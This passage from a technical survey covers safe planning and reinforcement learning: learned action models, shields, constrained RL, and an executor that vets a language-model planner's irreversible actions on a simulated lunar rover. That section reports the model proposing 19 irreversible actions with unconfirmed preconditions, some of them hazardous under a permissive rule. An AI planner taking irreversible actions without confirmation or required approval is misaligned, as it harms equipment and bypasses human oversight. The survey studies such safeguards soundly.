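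*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) evaluates a planner that enforces a barrier condition inside a learned model. Between a fifth and a quarter of episodes still ended in a violation. Most of these violations followed plans that the model had flagged as unsafe, and the system had no fallback for such cases. The violation rate therefore reflects the missing fallback as well as errors in the model.

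### Learning which actions are certain to work

A planner can avoid some model errors by using an action only where past executions prove that it will work. Stern and Juba (2017) developed this method in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* for agents whose actions must not fail, such as tiny robots delivering drugs inside a patient's body. The planner receives no description of the actions, only records of successful executions, for instance from when a person operated the machine. The records include the complete state before and after each action.

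Stern and Juba describe a state by variables, so a new value such as "position = G" automatically replaces the old one. For each action *a*, they take all recorded steps (*s*, *a*, *s*′) and set

pre′(*a*) = ⋂ *s*, the values that were true before every recorded execution,

eff′(*a*) = ⋃ (*s*′ ∖ *s*), the values that became true in at least one of them.

Suppose the depot has a gate, and the records contain two executions of "walk":

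| Execution | State before | State after | Preconditions learned so far | Effect learned so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at C, carrying a parcel, gate open | at G, carrying a parcel, gate open | at C, carrying a parcel, gate open | at G |
| 2 | at C, carrying nothing, gate open | at G, carrying nothing, gate open | at C, gate open | at G |

The second execution proves that the robot does not need a parcel to "walk". The gate was open both times, so the records are not enough to determine whether "walk" needs an open gate, opens the gate or has nothing to do with the gate. The learned model permits "walk" only when the gate is open, since all three possibilities give the same result in that case.

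The general proof follows the same reasoning. A true precondition must have held before every successful execution, so the learned preconditions include all the true ones. If no execution revealed one of an action's effects, the variable it sets must already have had the resulting value every time. That value is then a learned precondition, so the learned model permits the action only in states where the hidden effect changes nothing.

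Stern and Juba call a learned model safe if every action it permits is also applicable in the true model and leads to the same state. Any plan found with such a model therefore works in reality, and if the model predicts that the plan reaches no fail state, it reaches none in reality. But a model that is safe in this sense can still permit harmful actions. For example, if the records include a robot sliding from S into the pit, the learned model permits "slide".

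### How many executions are enough

The safety guarantee holds for any number of records, even none, because a planner with no records has no actions to use. More records make the planner able to solve more problems. Let |A| be the number of actions, |X| the number of variables and *d* the largest number of values a variable can have. Stern and Juba prove that

*m* ≥ (2 ln *d*) · |A| / ε · (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

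recorded executions of whole plans are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planner then solves a new solvable problem with probability at least 1 − ε.

One example has a truck, a package and three places. That gives two variables with at most four values each, and 12 actions (six moves, three pickups and three unloadings). For ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is about 7,260 executions. The bound grows with every place added, because the planner has to learn each move, such as A to B or B to C, as a separate action.

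Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, removed this dependence by learning one general description for each type of action. Their bound is

*m* ≥ (1/ε) · (2 ln 3 · N + ln(1/δ)),

where N counts the ways in which a type of fact can apply to an action's own parameters. In their version of the truck example, "truck at place" can apply to a move in two ways, to the place it leaves or the place it enters, and to loading and unloading in one way each. "Package on truck" applies once to loading and once to unloading. N is therefore 6, and 324 executions are enough for ε = δ = 0.05, however many trucks, packages and places there are.

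Far fewer executions were enough in tests on twelve competition domains. One execution can contain dozens of steps, so the program recovered the true model from a single execution in eleven domains and from two in the twelfth. But the researchers stopped each test when the learned model matched the true one, and a user who does not have the true model cannot tell when the two match.

These results rest on several assumptions:

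- Every action has one fixed result, with no effects that depend on circumstances.
- The records show the complete state without errors.
- Preconditions are simple lists of facts that must be true or false.
- In the version for general descriptions, each parameter of an action refers to a different object.
- For the bounds on *m* only, future problems come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

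The first assumption excludes the slip on the ledge. There is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten recorded crossings all succeed, in which case the learner would treat "cross" as certain to reach G. Later algorithms relax the assumption but give weaker guarantees. Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, learn an interval for each probability, but the true values lie inside the intervals only with high probability. Deng and Juba (2026), in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, handle actions with a small number of possible outcomes, each of which may change many variables together. Earlier work assumed that changes to different variables were independent.

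Errors in the records cause a similar loss. Juba and colleagues expect that random errors at known rates would still allow a guarantee that holds with high probability. If the world is also random and the error rates are unknown and differ between facts, they think learning a safe model is impossible, because nobody can tell a sensor error from a real exception.

### Solvable problems that the cautious model cannot solve

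If the gate in the example opens automatically, a robot that finds it shut could walk through, but the learned model forbids this, so the planner may report that no plan exists. Juba and colleagues prove that no other safe model consistent with the same records permits more plans, so a better algorithm would not help. Only a record of someone walking up to the shut gate would fix the problem.

Stern and Juba calculate how often a report of "no plan" is wrong. If a fraction μ of problems is solvable and the planner misses a fraction ε of those, the probability is

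ε μ / (1 − (1 − ε) μ).

With μ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this is 31%, so a planner that solves 95% of solvable problems can still be wrong in almost a third of the cases where it gives up.

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) offers a way to check such a report by also constructing an optimistic model, which permits whatever the records have not ruled out. If even this model has no plan, the problem has no solution. If only the optimistic model has a plan, the problem may or may not have a solution.

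The loss can be larger when actions involve numbers. The first algorithm in *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) permits an action only after one more independent observation than the action has relevant quantities. For example, an action that involves two quantities needs three observations that do not lie on one line. The paper's improved version can permit an action after one observation. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) extends the approach to actions whose effects depend on the state.

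### Leaving out unlikely outcomes for speed

Modellers sometimes leave out an unlikely outcome they know about, because planning with fewer outcomes is faster. If that outcome occurs, the agent has no instruction for it and must replan from the state it has reached. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, study cases where that state is dangerous. In their example, a robot on a pavement slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. If its model ignores sliding, a robot that slides has to replan while it is in the street.

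One method plans with a reduced model, which leaves out some of the possible outcomes of actions. It defines a negative side effect as a state that an action can lead to but the reduced model omits, and that the user has marked as unsafe for replanning. For each state, the method estimates from thirty samples how likely the agent is to reach a marked state. If this probability is at least 0.25, it considers all outcomes of each action there; otherwise, it considers only the most likely one.

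The tests covered charging an electric car, driving on a racetrack and sailing in changing winds. These are some of the averages over 100 trials:

| Problem | Side effects, most likely outcome only | Side effects, two outcomes per action | Side effects, mixed model | Planning time saved by the mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car charging, fourth reward function | 19.9 | 12.1 | 0 | 46% |
| Racetrack, ring 5 | 26.2 | 11.6 | 17.0 | 94% |
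| Sailing, size 40, goal in the middle | 9.6 | 33.2 | 1.1 | 85% |
| Sailing, size 80, goal in the middle | 52.9 | 11.6 | 0 | 97% |

The mixed model had the fewest side effects in 13 of 16 problem sets. Keeping two outcomes for every action was sometimes worse than keeping one, as in the smaller sailing problem, so the choice of outcomes matters more than their number. The mixed model also produced better plans, which cost 0.3% to 17% more than the optimum, compared with 9% to 88% more for plans based only on the most likely outcome.

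A probability threshold suits fairly common mishaps, but not rare, fatal ones. From the ledge, the probability of reaching the slope by crossing is 0.05, well below the threshold of 0.25. The mixed model would therefore leave out the slip, and the planner would send the robot across even if the user had marked the slope as unsafe. A lower threshold would keep the slip in the model but increase planning time.

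### Checking irreversible actions during execution

A plan can also fail because the world has changed since the planner produced it, or never matched the records. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that even a valid plan's preconditions may stop holding during execution. A check immediately before each action can catch this. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built such a check for a simulated rover that maintains a Moon base. A language model writes the plans, and a separate program, the executor, decides which actions may go ahead.

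In one mission, a module in a power unit has failed. The inventory lists a spare, but the spare is broken. The only working modules are in units that are switched on, and removing one permanently damages its connector, so the rover needs approval from Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon set below the horizon.

The executor marks each fact as true, false or undecided. Only trusted initial knowledge and measurements can settle a fact. The inventory and the language model's claims cannot. The executor then applies different rules to two classes of action:

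- It permits a reversible action unless a precondition is known to be false, because a wrong guess should cost only time.
- It permits an irreversible action only when measurements have confirmed every precondition. If some are undecided, it works out the cheapest measurements that would settle them in time. If there are none, it stops and names the blocked action.

Approval from Earth counts as a precondition, and only a request to Earth can determine whether it is met. Huang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no irreversible action starts while one of its preconditions is false, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. The proof shows by induction that every fact marked true or false has that value.

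The theorem assumes that:

- the trusted initial knowledge is correct;
- a measurement is right whenever it gives a definite answer, although it may give none;
- actions change only the facts listed as their effects, and measuring changes nothing;
- other facts can change by themselves only if the rover's telemetry reads them before every action, and none of them changes between that reading and the action.

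Huang and colleagues compared their rule with two others. They ran 21,000 simplified trials per rule with perfect measurements, and fewer runs in a detailed physical simulation. They counted an action as hazardous if it was irreversible and began when a precondition was false.

| Rule | Simplified trials with a hazardous action | Median time relative to the fastest run, detailed simulation |
|---|---|---|
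| Confirm preconditions of every action | 0 | 1.50 |
| Confirm preconditions of irreversible actions only | 0 | 1.10 |
| Permit any action unless a precondition is known to be false | about 7% | 1.13 |

The times leave out the language model's own computation, which took a median of 744 seconds per run under Huang and colleagues' rule.

Confirming every precondition sometimes left the rover stuck. It could not put down an item without confirming that a support was free, and it could not read the support's label until its gripper was empty.

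In the detailed simulation, Huang and colleagues' rule blocked all 23 proposals to take an irreversible action with an undecided precondition. The researchers had inserted four of these proposals, and the language model had made the other 19 in normal operation. Under the permissive rule, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight of the actions were hazardous. In six of those eight, the rover transferred cargo to an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground.

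In the simulation, 0.72% of 5,537 sensor readings were wrong. In further simplified trials, no hazardous actions occurred with error rates of up to 2%, but two occurred in 1,000 trials at 5% and four in 1,000 at 10%. These trials assumed independent errors, but dust on a camera could make many readings wrong at once. Huang and colleagues leave such correlated errors to future work.

The check tolerates some gaps in the planner's model. In six missions, the planner's model did not include the cause of the fault. For example, a closed shutter made a unit overheat again after each reset. The language model found a remedy in all 18 standard runs of these missions. Its experiments were safe because opening a shutter and resetting a unit are reversible.

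Other gaps caused permanent losses. The rover sometimes dropped items, and in five of the 58 runs under Huang and colleagues' rule, an item came to rest where the rover could not retrieve it. None of these runs counted as hazardous, because the classification assumes that actions have their intended effects, and under that assumption picking up an item is reversible. The slip on the ledge is similar. The executor could confirm that the robot is at L before it crosses, but this would not stop the robot from slipping.

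### Which errors each method covers

| Error | Safe action-model learning | Mixed reduced model | Check before irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A precondition is missing | covered, if the records include the relevant fact | not covered | not covered |
| The agent is wrong about the current state | not covered | not covered | covered for irreversible actions, if measurements are sound |
| A possible outcome is missing | covered only by the versions for random outcomes, with high probability | covered if the full model lists it and danger is likely enough | not covered |
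| A fail state is missing | not covered | not covered | not covered |

Data and measurement cannot fill the gap in the last row. Suppose the depot model includes the slip with its exact probability, but the specification does not list the pit as a fail state. Every safety check accepts "cross", because falling into the pit does not violate the specification. Records of past executions show that the robot fell into the pit, but not that this was unacceptable. On the Moon, the executor protects the connectors because its designers knew that removing a module damages them and classed the action as irreversible. If they had classed it as reversible, the rover could have removed a module without waiting for approval from Earth.

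## Shielding: blocking unsafe actions while an agent learns or acts

The planners described so far use a model to choose their actions. An agent that uses reinforcement learning instead finds its policy by trial and error. At each step it observes the state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It gradually adjusts its policy to increase the average value of the return,

*r*₁ + ρ *r*₂ + ρ² *r*₃ + …,

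where *r*₁, *r*₂, … are the successive rewards and the discount factor ρ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action leads to each possible next state with a certain probability. The agent does not need to know these probabilities.

Without a shield, an agent can learn that crossing the ledge is dangerous only by falling into the pit, probably several times. A large penalty for falling helps the agent learn faster but does not prevent the first fall. A shield prevents it by blocking or replacing unsafe actions before the agent carries them out.

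### How to build a shield

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues developed shielding for hardware too complex to verify in *Shield Synthesis* (2015). One of their examples is a traffic-light controller at a crossing, which must never show green to both roads and must turn both lights red when an emergency vehicle approaches. The shield reads the controller's output and corrects it whenever it would break a rule. *Shield Synthesis* requires correctness, meaning that the corrected output always obeys the rules, and minimum interference, meaning that the shield changes the output only when necessary. The second requirement rules out a shield that keeps both lights red forever.

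Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted shields to learning agents. They build one as follows:

1. Translate the safety specification into an automaton, a small machine that follows a run step by step and enters an error state if the run breaks a rule.
2. Write an abstraction of the environment. This is a simplified model that includes everything the environment can do but may omit details that do not affect safety.
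3. Combine the two into a game in which the environment chooses what happens next, within the limits of the abstraction, and the agent chooses actions. The agent wins if it never reaches an error state.
4. Solve the game with the same kind of fixed-point computation that finds the unsafe region U.
5. For each safe state *s*, list the actions that cannot lead into U:

allowed(*s*) = {*a* : γ(*s*, *a*) ∩ U = ∅}.

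Their example is a hot-water tank that must never run dry or reach 100 litres. After the agent opens or closes the inlet valve, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds, so the automaton tracks the time since the last switch. In the abstraction, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The resulting game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because from 94 litres three seconds of inflow could bring the level to 100.

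The agent must keep the heater's energy use low without being given information about how energy use depends on the water level. The shield does not need this information. In the experiment, agents found the best policy both with and without a shield, but much sooner with one.

### A shield for the depot

For the specification "never in P", the depot's unsafe region is {S, P}, and the shield is a short table:

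| State | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| D, depot | corridor, ledge | none |
| C, corridor | walk, shortcut | none |
| K, locked room | wait | none |
| L, ledge | back | cross |
| G, goal | stay | none |

The table omits S and P because a robot that starts in a safe state and obeys the shield never reaches them. The shield still allows "shortcut" because the locked room, though a dead end, is outside the unsafe region.

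Whether a learning agent takes the shortcut depends on its rewards. Suppose each action's reward is minus its cost, and ρ is 0.7. Walking from C to G costs 5. Taking the shortcut and then waiting forever costs 1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + …, which is about 3.3, so the best policy by this measure is to stay in the locked room. With ρ above 0.8, walking is better. A large enough reward for reaching G would also make walking better, but in both cases the robot reaches its goal because of the reward, not the shield.

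A stricter specification could treat dead ends as fail states, and the shield would then also block "shortcut". The robot could still go back and forth between the depot and the ledge forever.

### Before or after the agent's choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield. One is before the agent's choice, where a preemptive shield gives the agent the list of allowed actions to choose from. For the learning algorithm, this is the same as learning in an environment where the unsafe actions do not exist.

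A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. It can be added to a policy that has already finished training, and the learning program needs no changes. However, someone has to decide what the agent should learn from a replaced action. Suppose the robot chooses "cross" and the shield makes it go back:

- The agent can receive a penalty for "cross". It then tends to stop choosing it, but nothing guarantees that the final policy never does.
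- The agent can credit "cross" with the reward that "back" earned. It may then go on choosing "cross" indefinitely, which is harmless as long as the shield turns each attempt into "back".

In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training. If an engineer removed it in the second case, the robot might walk straight across the ledge.

Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank several actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. The agent can then learn about several actions in one step. In one of their grid worlds, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties for unsafe ones found the best path.

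### What the guarantee covers

A shielded agent never enters a fail state if

- it starts in a safe state,
- the abstraction includes everything the real environment can do,
- the shield receives correct information about the state, and
- the shield stays active.

The guarantee does not depend on the agent's policy, so it holds from the first step of training, when the agent may be acting at random. The agent can repeat any allowed action without limit, including useless and wasteful ones. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, taking it creates a risk that no later choice can remove.

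The shield is meant to work only in environments that fit the abstraction, so the construction counts any event that contradicts the abstraction as a win for the agent. After such an event, the shield allows every action. Suppose the robot takes "corridor" but a faulty wheel puts it on the ledge, which the abstraction rules out. A shield built exactly this way would then allow "cross". The simple table above would still block that action, because the table depends only on the current state.

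### Accepting a small risk

If almost every action carries some danger, a shield that tolerates no risk blocks almost everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare the risks of the available actions. Let risk(*s*, *a*) be the probability of ever reaching a fail state if the agent takes *a* in *s* and then makes the safest possible choices. Let best(*s*) be the lowest risk of any action in *s*. Their shield allows *a* if

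δ · risk(*s*, *a*) ≤ best(*s*), where 0 ≤ δ ≤ 1.

The shield allows only the safest actions when δ = 1 and every action when δ = 0. On the ledge, "cross" has a risk of 0.05 and "back" has a risk of 0, so the shield blocks "cross" for every δ above 0. If the ledge were crumbling and "back" had a risk of 0.02, with "cross" still at 0.05, the shield would allow "cross" for any δ up to 0.4.

This rule always leaves the agent at least one action, because the safest one passes. A fixed limit on risk is easier to interpret but may block every action. A limit of 0.1 allows "cross", while a limit of 0.01 blocks it.

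Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the game Pac-Man, where the agent has to collect dots without meeting a ghost. They calculated risks only for the next ten steps. These are averages over 300 training games, with computing times for a single processor core:

| Ghosts | Time to build the shield | Games won without the shield | Games won with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% |
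| 2 | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% |
| 3 | 1 hour | 1% | 7% |
| 4 | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% |

Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to stop three or four ghosts from surrounding the agent. The shield still raised the average score with four ghosts from −129 to 340, because the agent survived longer.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests an agent crossing a slippery grid beside lava. With a shield set to risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely slipped into the lava. Without a shield, it also learned to earn reasonable rewards but kept falling in throughout training.

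### Limiting the total risk

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk of a run. Suppose a route crosses three ledges like L, each with a 5% risk of a fall and a safe detour, and the total risk may not exceed 10%. A limit of 10% per action allows all three crossings, but a robot that makes them all falls with probability 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that, in general, no shield can keep risk within a set limit without ever interfering with a policy that already meets it. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into the left or the right room. Each room has a safe door and a door to a pit, and the total risk of falling may be at most 50%. A policy that takes the pit door in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to fall. When the robot heads for the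 pit door in the left room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the right one. If the shield blocks the move, it may be interfering with an acceptable policy. If it allows the move in both rooms, the risk can reach 100%. The problem disappears when the permitted risk is zero, because every pit door is then forbidden.

Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that always respect the limit but allow only some of the acceptable policies. Their online version starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it reviews the choices the agent tried to make and permits a choice if even the most dangerous combination of permitted choices stays within the limit. In the two-room example, the first pit door that the agent tries becomes available in later episodes and the other stays blocked. The update has to wait until the episode ends because a shield that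 approved choices immediately would approve the pit door in whichever room the robot entered, and the robot would always fall. An offline version builds the shield in advance from a log of the agent's behaviour.

They tested the shields on a small corridor with a pit, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery problems, the largest with about 87,000 states. The table shows results for an agent that ignores safety. Each cell gives the probability of failure, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed:

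| Problem | Risk limit | No shield | Only the safest actions | Limit per action | Online shield | Offline shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10.0%, 20% | 10.0%, 20% |
| Power management | 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 4.7%, 84% | 5.0%, 85% |
| Smaller drone problem | 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Larger drone problem | 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% |

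The per-action limit was unreliable. It had no effect in two of these problems and blocked nearly everything in the corridor, but in the larger drone problem it met the safety limit while allowing the agent more choices than the new shields did. Having more choices gives an agent more opportunity to earn reward, but the share of choices allowed does not measure how much it earns.

The new shields were slower, but not prohibitively so. With simulation time included, the online shield handled between 700 and 1,800 decisions per second on one processor core, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the shield that allows only the safest actions. Calculating the minimum risks beforehand took less than a second.

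Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get around the two-room problem by having the agent declare, with each action, how much risk budget it will have in each possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these amounts may not exceed the current budget. Before the coin toss, for example, the agent can assign a budget of 100% to the left room and 0% to the right, which averages 50%. The shield can then allow the pit door in the left room and block the one in the right.

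Suppose the budget is 10%. Crossing the first ledge causes a fall with probability 0.05, and a fall uses a budget of 100%, so the budget *v* after a successful crossing must satisfy 0.05 + 0.95*v* ≤ 0.1. This leaves about 5.3%, enough for a second crossing. After that only 0.3% remains, so the robot cannot simply cross the third ledge and has to take the detour. The two crossings have a total risk of 9.75%, just within the limit.

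### When the agent cannot see the whole state

All these shields require the current state as input. Suppose a robot restarts in fog and cannot determine whether it is in the corridor or on the ledge, and has the commands "forward" and "back" in both places. A shield can track every state the robot might be in and allow a command only if it is safe in all of them. It then blocks "forward", which is unsafe on the ledge, even if the robot is in the corridor.

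*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) studies shields for this setting, with specifications that require the agent to reach a goal as well as avoid failure. Computing these shields is difficult because there are so many possible lists. Even the depot's seven states allow 2⁷ − 1 = 127. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) limits this number by computing separate shields for parts of the environment and connecting them. The method needs a model of which transitions are possible, though the model can include some that never occur.

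Noisy sensors cause a related problem, because the list of states the agent might be in may include nearly every state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) proposes adjusting the probability of each action instead of forbidding actions. If sensor readings indicate that the robot may be on the ledge, the shield makes "forward" less likely. This no longer guarantees that the agent never takes a dangerous action.

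The paper argues that its method guarantees convergence in deep reinforcement learning, whereas shields that reject actions do not. Alshiekh and colleagues claim that a rejecting shield preserves any convergence guarantee an algorithm has for ordinary MDPs. Their argument requires the agent to observe the shield's internal state as well as the environment's, and a post-posed shield to choose replacement actions by a fixed rule.

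### Computing the shield during execution

A complete table of allowed actions covers many states the agent will never visit. As Heck and colleagues explain, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids this by evaluating actions while the agent is running, looking a fixed number of steps ahead. This saves computation but can miss a failure beyond those steps.

### When the model is missing or too large

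People often choose reinforcement learning because they have no good model of the environment, but a shield requires a model. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main disadvantage of their approach but argue that it is unavoidable, since nobody can tell which actions to forbid in a state without knowing something about what those actions do. They add that the model can be rough, provided it includes too many possible behaviors of the environment rather than too few.

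A shield's model can be much smaller than the full environment. In Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' version of Pac-Man, each of the maze's 28 free cells may contain a coin, so there are 2²⁸, or about 268 million, arrangements of coins for every position of Pac-Man and the ghost. Coins affect the reward but not the danger, so the shield can ignore them, and its model has only 4,624 states. Jansen and colleagues reduced one of their Pac-Man problems from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹² in a similar way. Because that was still too many to examine together, they checked small parts of the problem separately.

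If the probabilities are unknown, a shield can use estimates from recorded or simulated steps. The simplest estimate is the observed frequency, but it can be badly wrong when data are scarce. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead calculate an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence, and assume the worst value in it. For the slip on the ledge, with 95% confidence and a risk limit of 10%, this gives:

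| Crossings | Slips | Observed frequency | Interval | "Cross" using the frequency | "Cross" using the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 31% | allowed | blocked |
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 1.6% to 11.3% | allowed | blocked |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 3.7% to 6.5% | allowed | allowed |

In a larger model the intervals must be wider, because all of them have to be correct at once.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared shields based on intervals and shields based on frequencies with one built from the true probabilities. The six test problems were two versions each of Pac-Man, a grid world with bombs and a media-streaming task. They sampled each action in each state up to 20,000 times in a simulator and repeated the training three times. The interval-based shields met the required level of safety. With few samples, agents using them earned less reward, and in a slippery version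 of Pac-Man the intervals were at first too wide to build a shield. With more samples, the agents' rewards came close to those earned with the true probabilities. Agents using the frequency-based shields often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety requirement at small and moderate sample sizes.

Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, which is too few to confirm a demanding requirement. One of the grid-world problems requires 99% safety, and a policy that is only 95% safe would still complete all 15 episodes safely 46% of the time. The main evidence for the method's safety is therefore the proof. It holds only if the method has either a complete list of possible outcomes or a known minimum probability for each, because no number of samples can show that an outcome never happens. An outcome rarer than that minimum could go unnoticed.

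A real robot that crossed the ledge 1,000 times to estimate the risk would fall about 50 times, so sampling also requires a simulator with accurate probabilities or records of past accidents. Other methods learn the shield during training. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds an approximate safety model while the agent learns, and *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) uses the disasters that actions cause to learn which actions to block. The second method can stop a robot from repeating a fall if the robot survives the first one.

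## Constrained reinforcement learning and how the guarantees compare

A shield needs at least a rough model of what each action can do. Constrained reinforcement learning can work without one because the agent learns about danger as it learns about reward, from a number it receives at each step. The guarantee is weaker because it limits the average amount of harm but doesn't rule out harm in a particular run.

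### Rewards with a limit on average harm

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a Markov decision process with one or more safety costs, each with its own limit. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) gives the standard account. A safety cost measures harm, for example 1 whenever the robot enters the pit, and is separate from the action costs that a planner minimises.

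Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the expected safety cost of a policy π as

J_C(π) = E[*c*₀ + ρ *c*₁ + ρ² *c*₂ + …],

where *c*ₜ is the safety cost at step *t*, ρ is the discount factor and E is the average over all runs, weighted by their probabilities. With J(π) for the expected return and *d* for the limit, the problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ *d*.

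In the depot, let the reward be minus the action cost and let ρ be 1. The robot can fall into the pit at most once per run, so J_C(π) is the probability of a fall. Suppose the limit is 0.02, and the robot takes the ledge with probability *q* and the corridor otherwise. Then

0.05*q* ≤ 0.02, so *q* ≤ 0.4,

and the average action cost is 2*q* + 6(1 − *q*) = 6 − 4*q*. The best policy therefore takes the ledge in 40% of runs and the corridor in 60%, at an average cost of 4.4, compared with 6 for the corridor alone.

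This policy has to be random, because always taking the ledge breaks the limit and always taking the corridor leaves some of the permitted risk unused. Under mild conditions, a CMDP with one limit has an optimal solution that mixes at most two deterministic policies.

A discount factor below 1 would loosen the limit. The robot enters the pit on its third step, so with ρ = 0.7 a fall counts as only 0.7² = 0.49. A limit of 0.02 would then let the robot take the ledge in 82% of runs and fall in 4.1% of all runs. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids this problem by assigning the same safety cost to every run that breaks the rule, however late the violation.

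### Solving a known model exactly

If the model is known and not too large, linear programming gives the exact answer. The unknowns *x*(*s*, *a*) are the expected numbers of times the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, with later times counting for less if ρ is below 1. *Linear programming formulation*, a set of course notes, sets out such a program. Its main condition is that, for every state *s*,

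Σₐ *x*(*s*, *a*) = *p*(*s*) + ρ Σ P(*s* | *s*′, *a*′) *x*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *p*(*s*) is the probability of starting in *s*, and the second sum covers every action *a*′ in every state *s*′ that might lead to *s*. With ρ = 1, this means that the agent acts in a state as often as it starts or arrives there. The total reward and the total safety cost are both weighted sums of the unknowns, so the limit is just one more linear condition.

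For the depot, leaving out G and P because the robot stays there for free, the solution is:

| Action | Expected uses per run | Cost per use | Contribution to average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| walk | 0.6 | 5 | 3.0 |
| ledge | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| cross | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| slide | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 4.4. "Slide" is the only action that leads into the pit, so its expected use, 0.02, is also the probability of a fall. The policy follows from the ratios, so at D the robot takes the ledge with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6).

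### Putting a price on harm

An agent without a model cannot write down this program. The Lagrangian method instead gives the safety cost a price, λ, and adjusts the price until the limit holds:

1. Start with some price, often 0.
2. Improve the policy for a combined reward, which is the ordinary reward minus λ times the safety cost.
3. Run the new policy and estimate its average safety cost, J_C(π).
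4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − *d*)), where α sets how quickly the price changes. Return to step 2.

In the depot, the ledge route has a combined cost of 2 + 0.05λ and the corridor route costs 6, so they are equal at λ = 80. Suppose λ starts at 0, α is 100, and the robot always finds the best policy for the current λ. The ledge route exceeds the limit by 0.03, so each update raises λ by 3. λ passes 80 after 27 updates. Until then, the robot takes the ledge route in every run and fails at two and a half times the permitted rate.

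At λ = 81 the robot switches to the corridor. The failure rate is then 0.02 below the limit, so λ falls by 2, to 79, and the robot goes back to the ledge. From then on, every five updates contain two ledge policies and three corridor policies. Their average is the 40/60 mixture, but each policy alone is either too dangerous or does worse on the objective than necessary. Achieving the mixture requires choosing among the policies at random or using a policy that is itself random.

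With the right multiplier λ, the combined problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. At λ = 80, the ledge route gives 2 + 80 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 4.4 and the corridor gives 6 + 80 × (0 − 0.02) = 4.4. Altman proved that the two corresponding linear programs have equal optimal values under suitable conditions. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits Paternain and colleagues with a similar result for constrained reinforcement learning. These results justify searching for λ, but they do not guarantee that the policies used during the search are safe.

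A fixed price chosen in advance is hard to get right. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tasks, a simulated four-legged robot earned rewards for running in a circle but had to stay inside a safe zone. With a price of 1 it broke the limit massively, and with a price of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. Adjusting the price helps, but often too slowly. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) measured how often agents were over the limit during training:

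| Task | Standard Lagrangian method | PID version | ADRC version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| CarCircle | 47% | 53% | 21% |
| RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| RacecarPush | 58% | 71% | 47% |

The PID and ADRC versions use techniques from control engineering to keep the penalty weight from overshooting. The ADRC version, which the paper proposes, did best on every task, but in three of the four it still exceeded the limit about half the time.

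### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to meet the limit, at least approximately, and not only the final one. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), makes small changes to a neural network and predicts the effect of each change before making it:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. From the records, estimate how small changes to the network would affect the expected reward and the expected safety cost.
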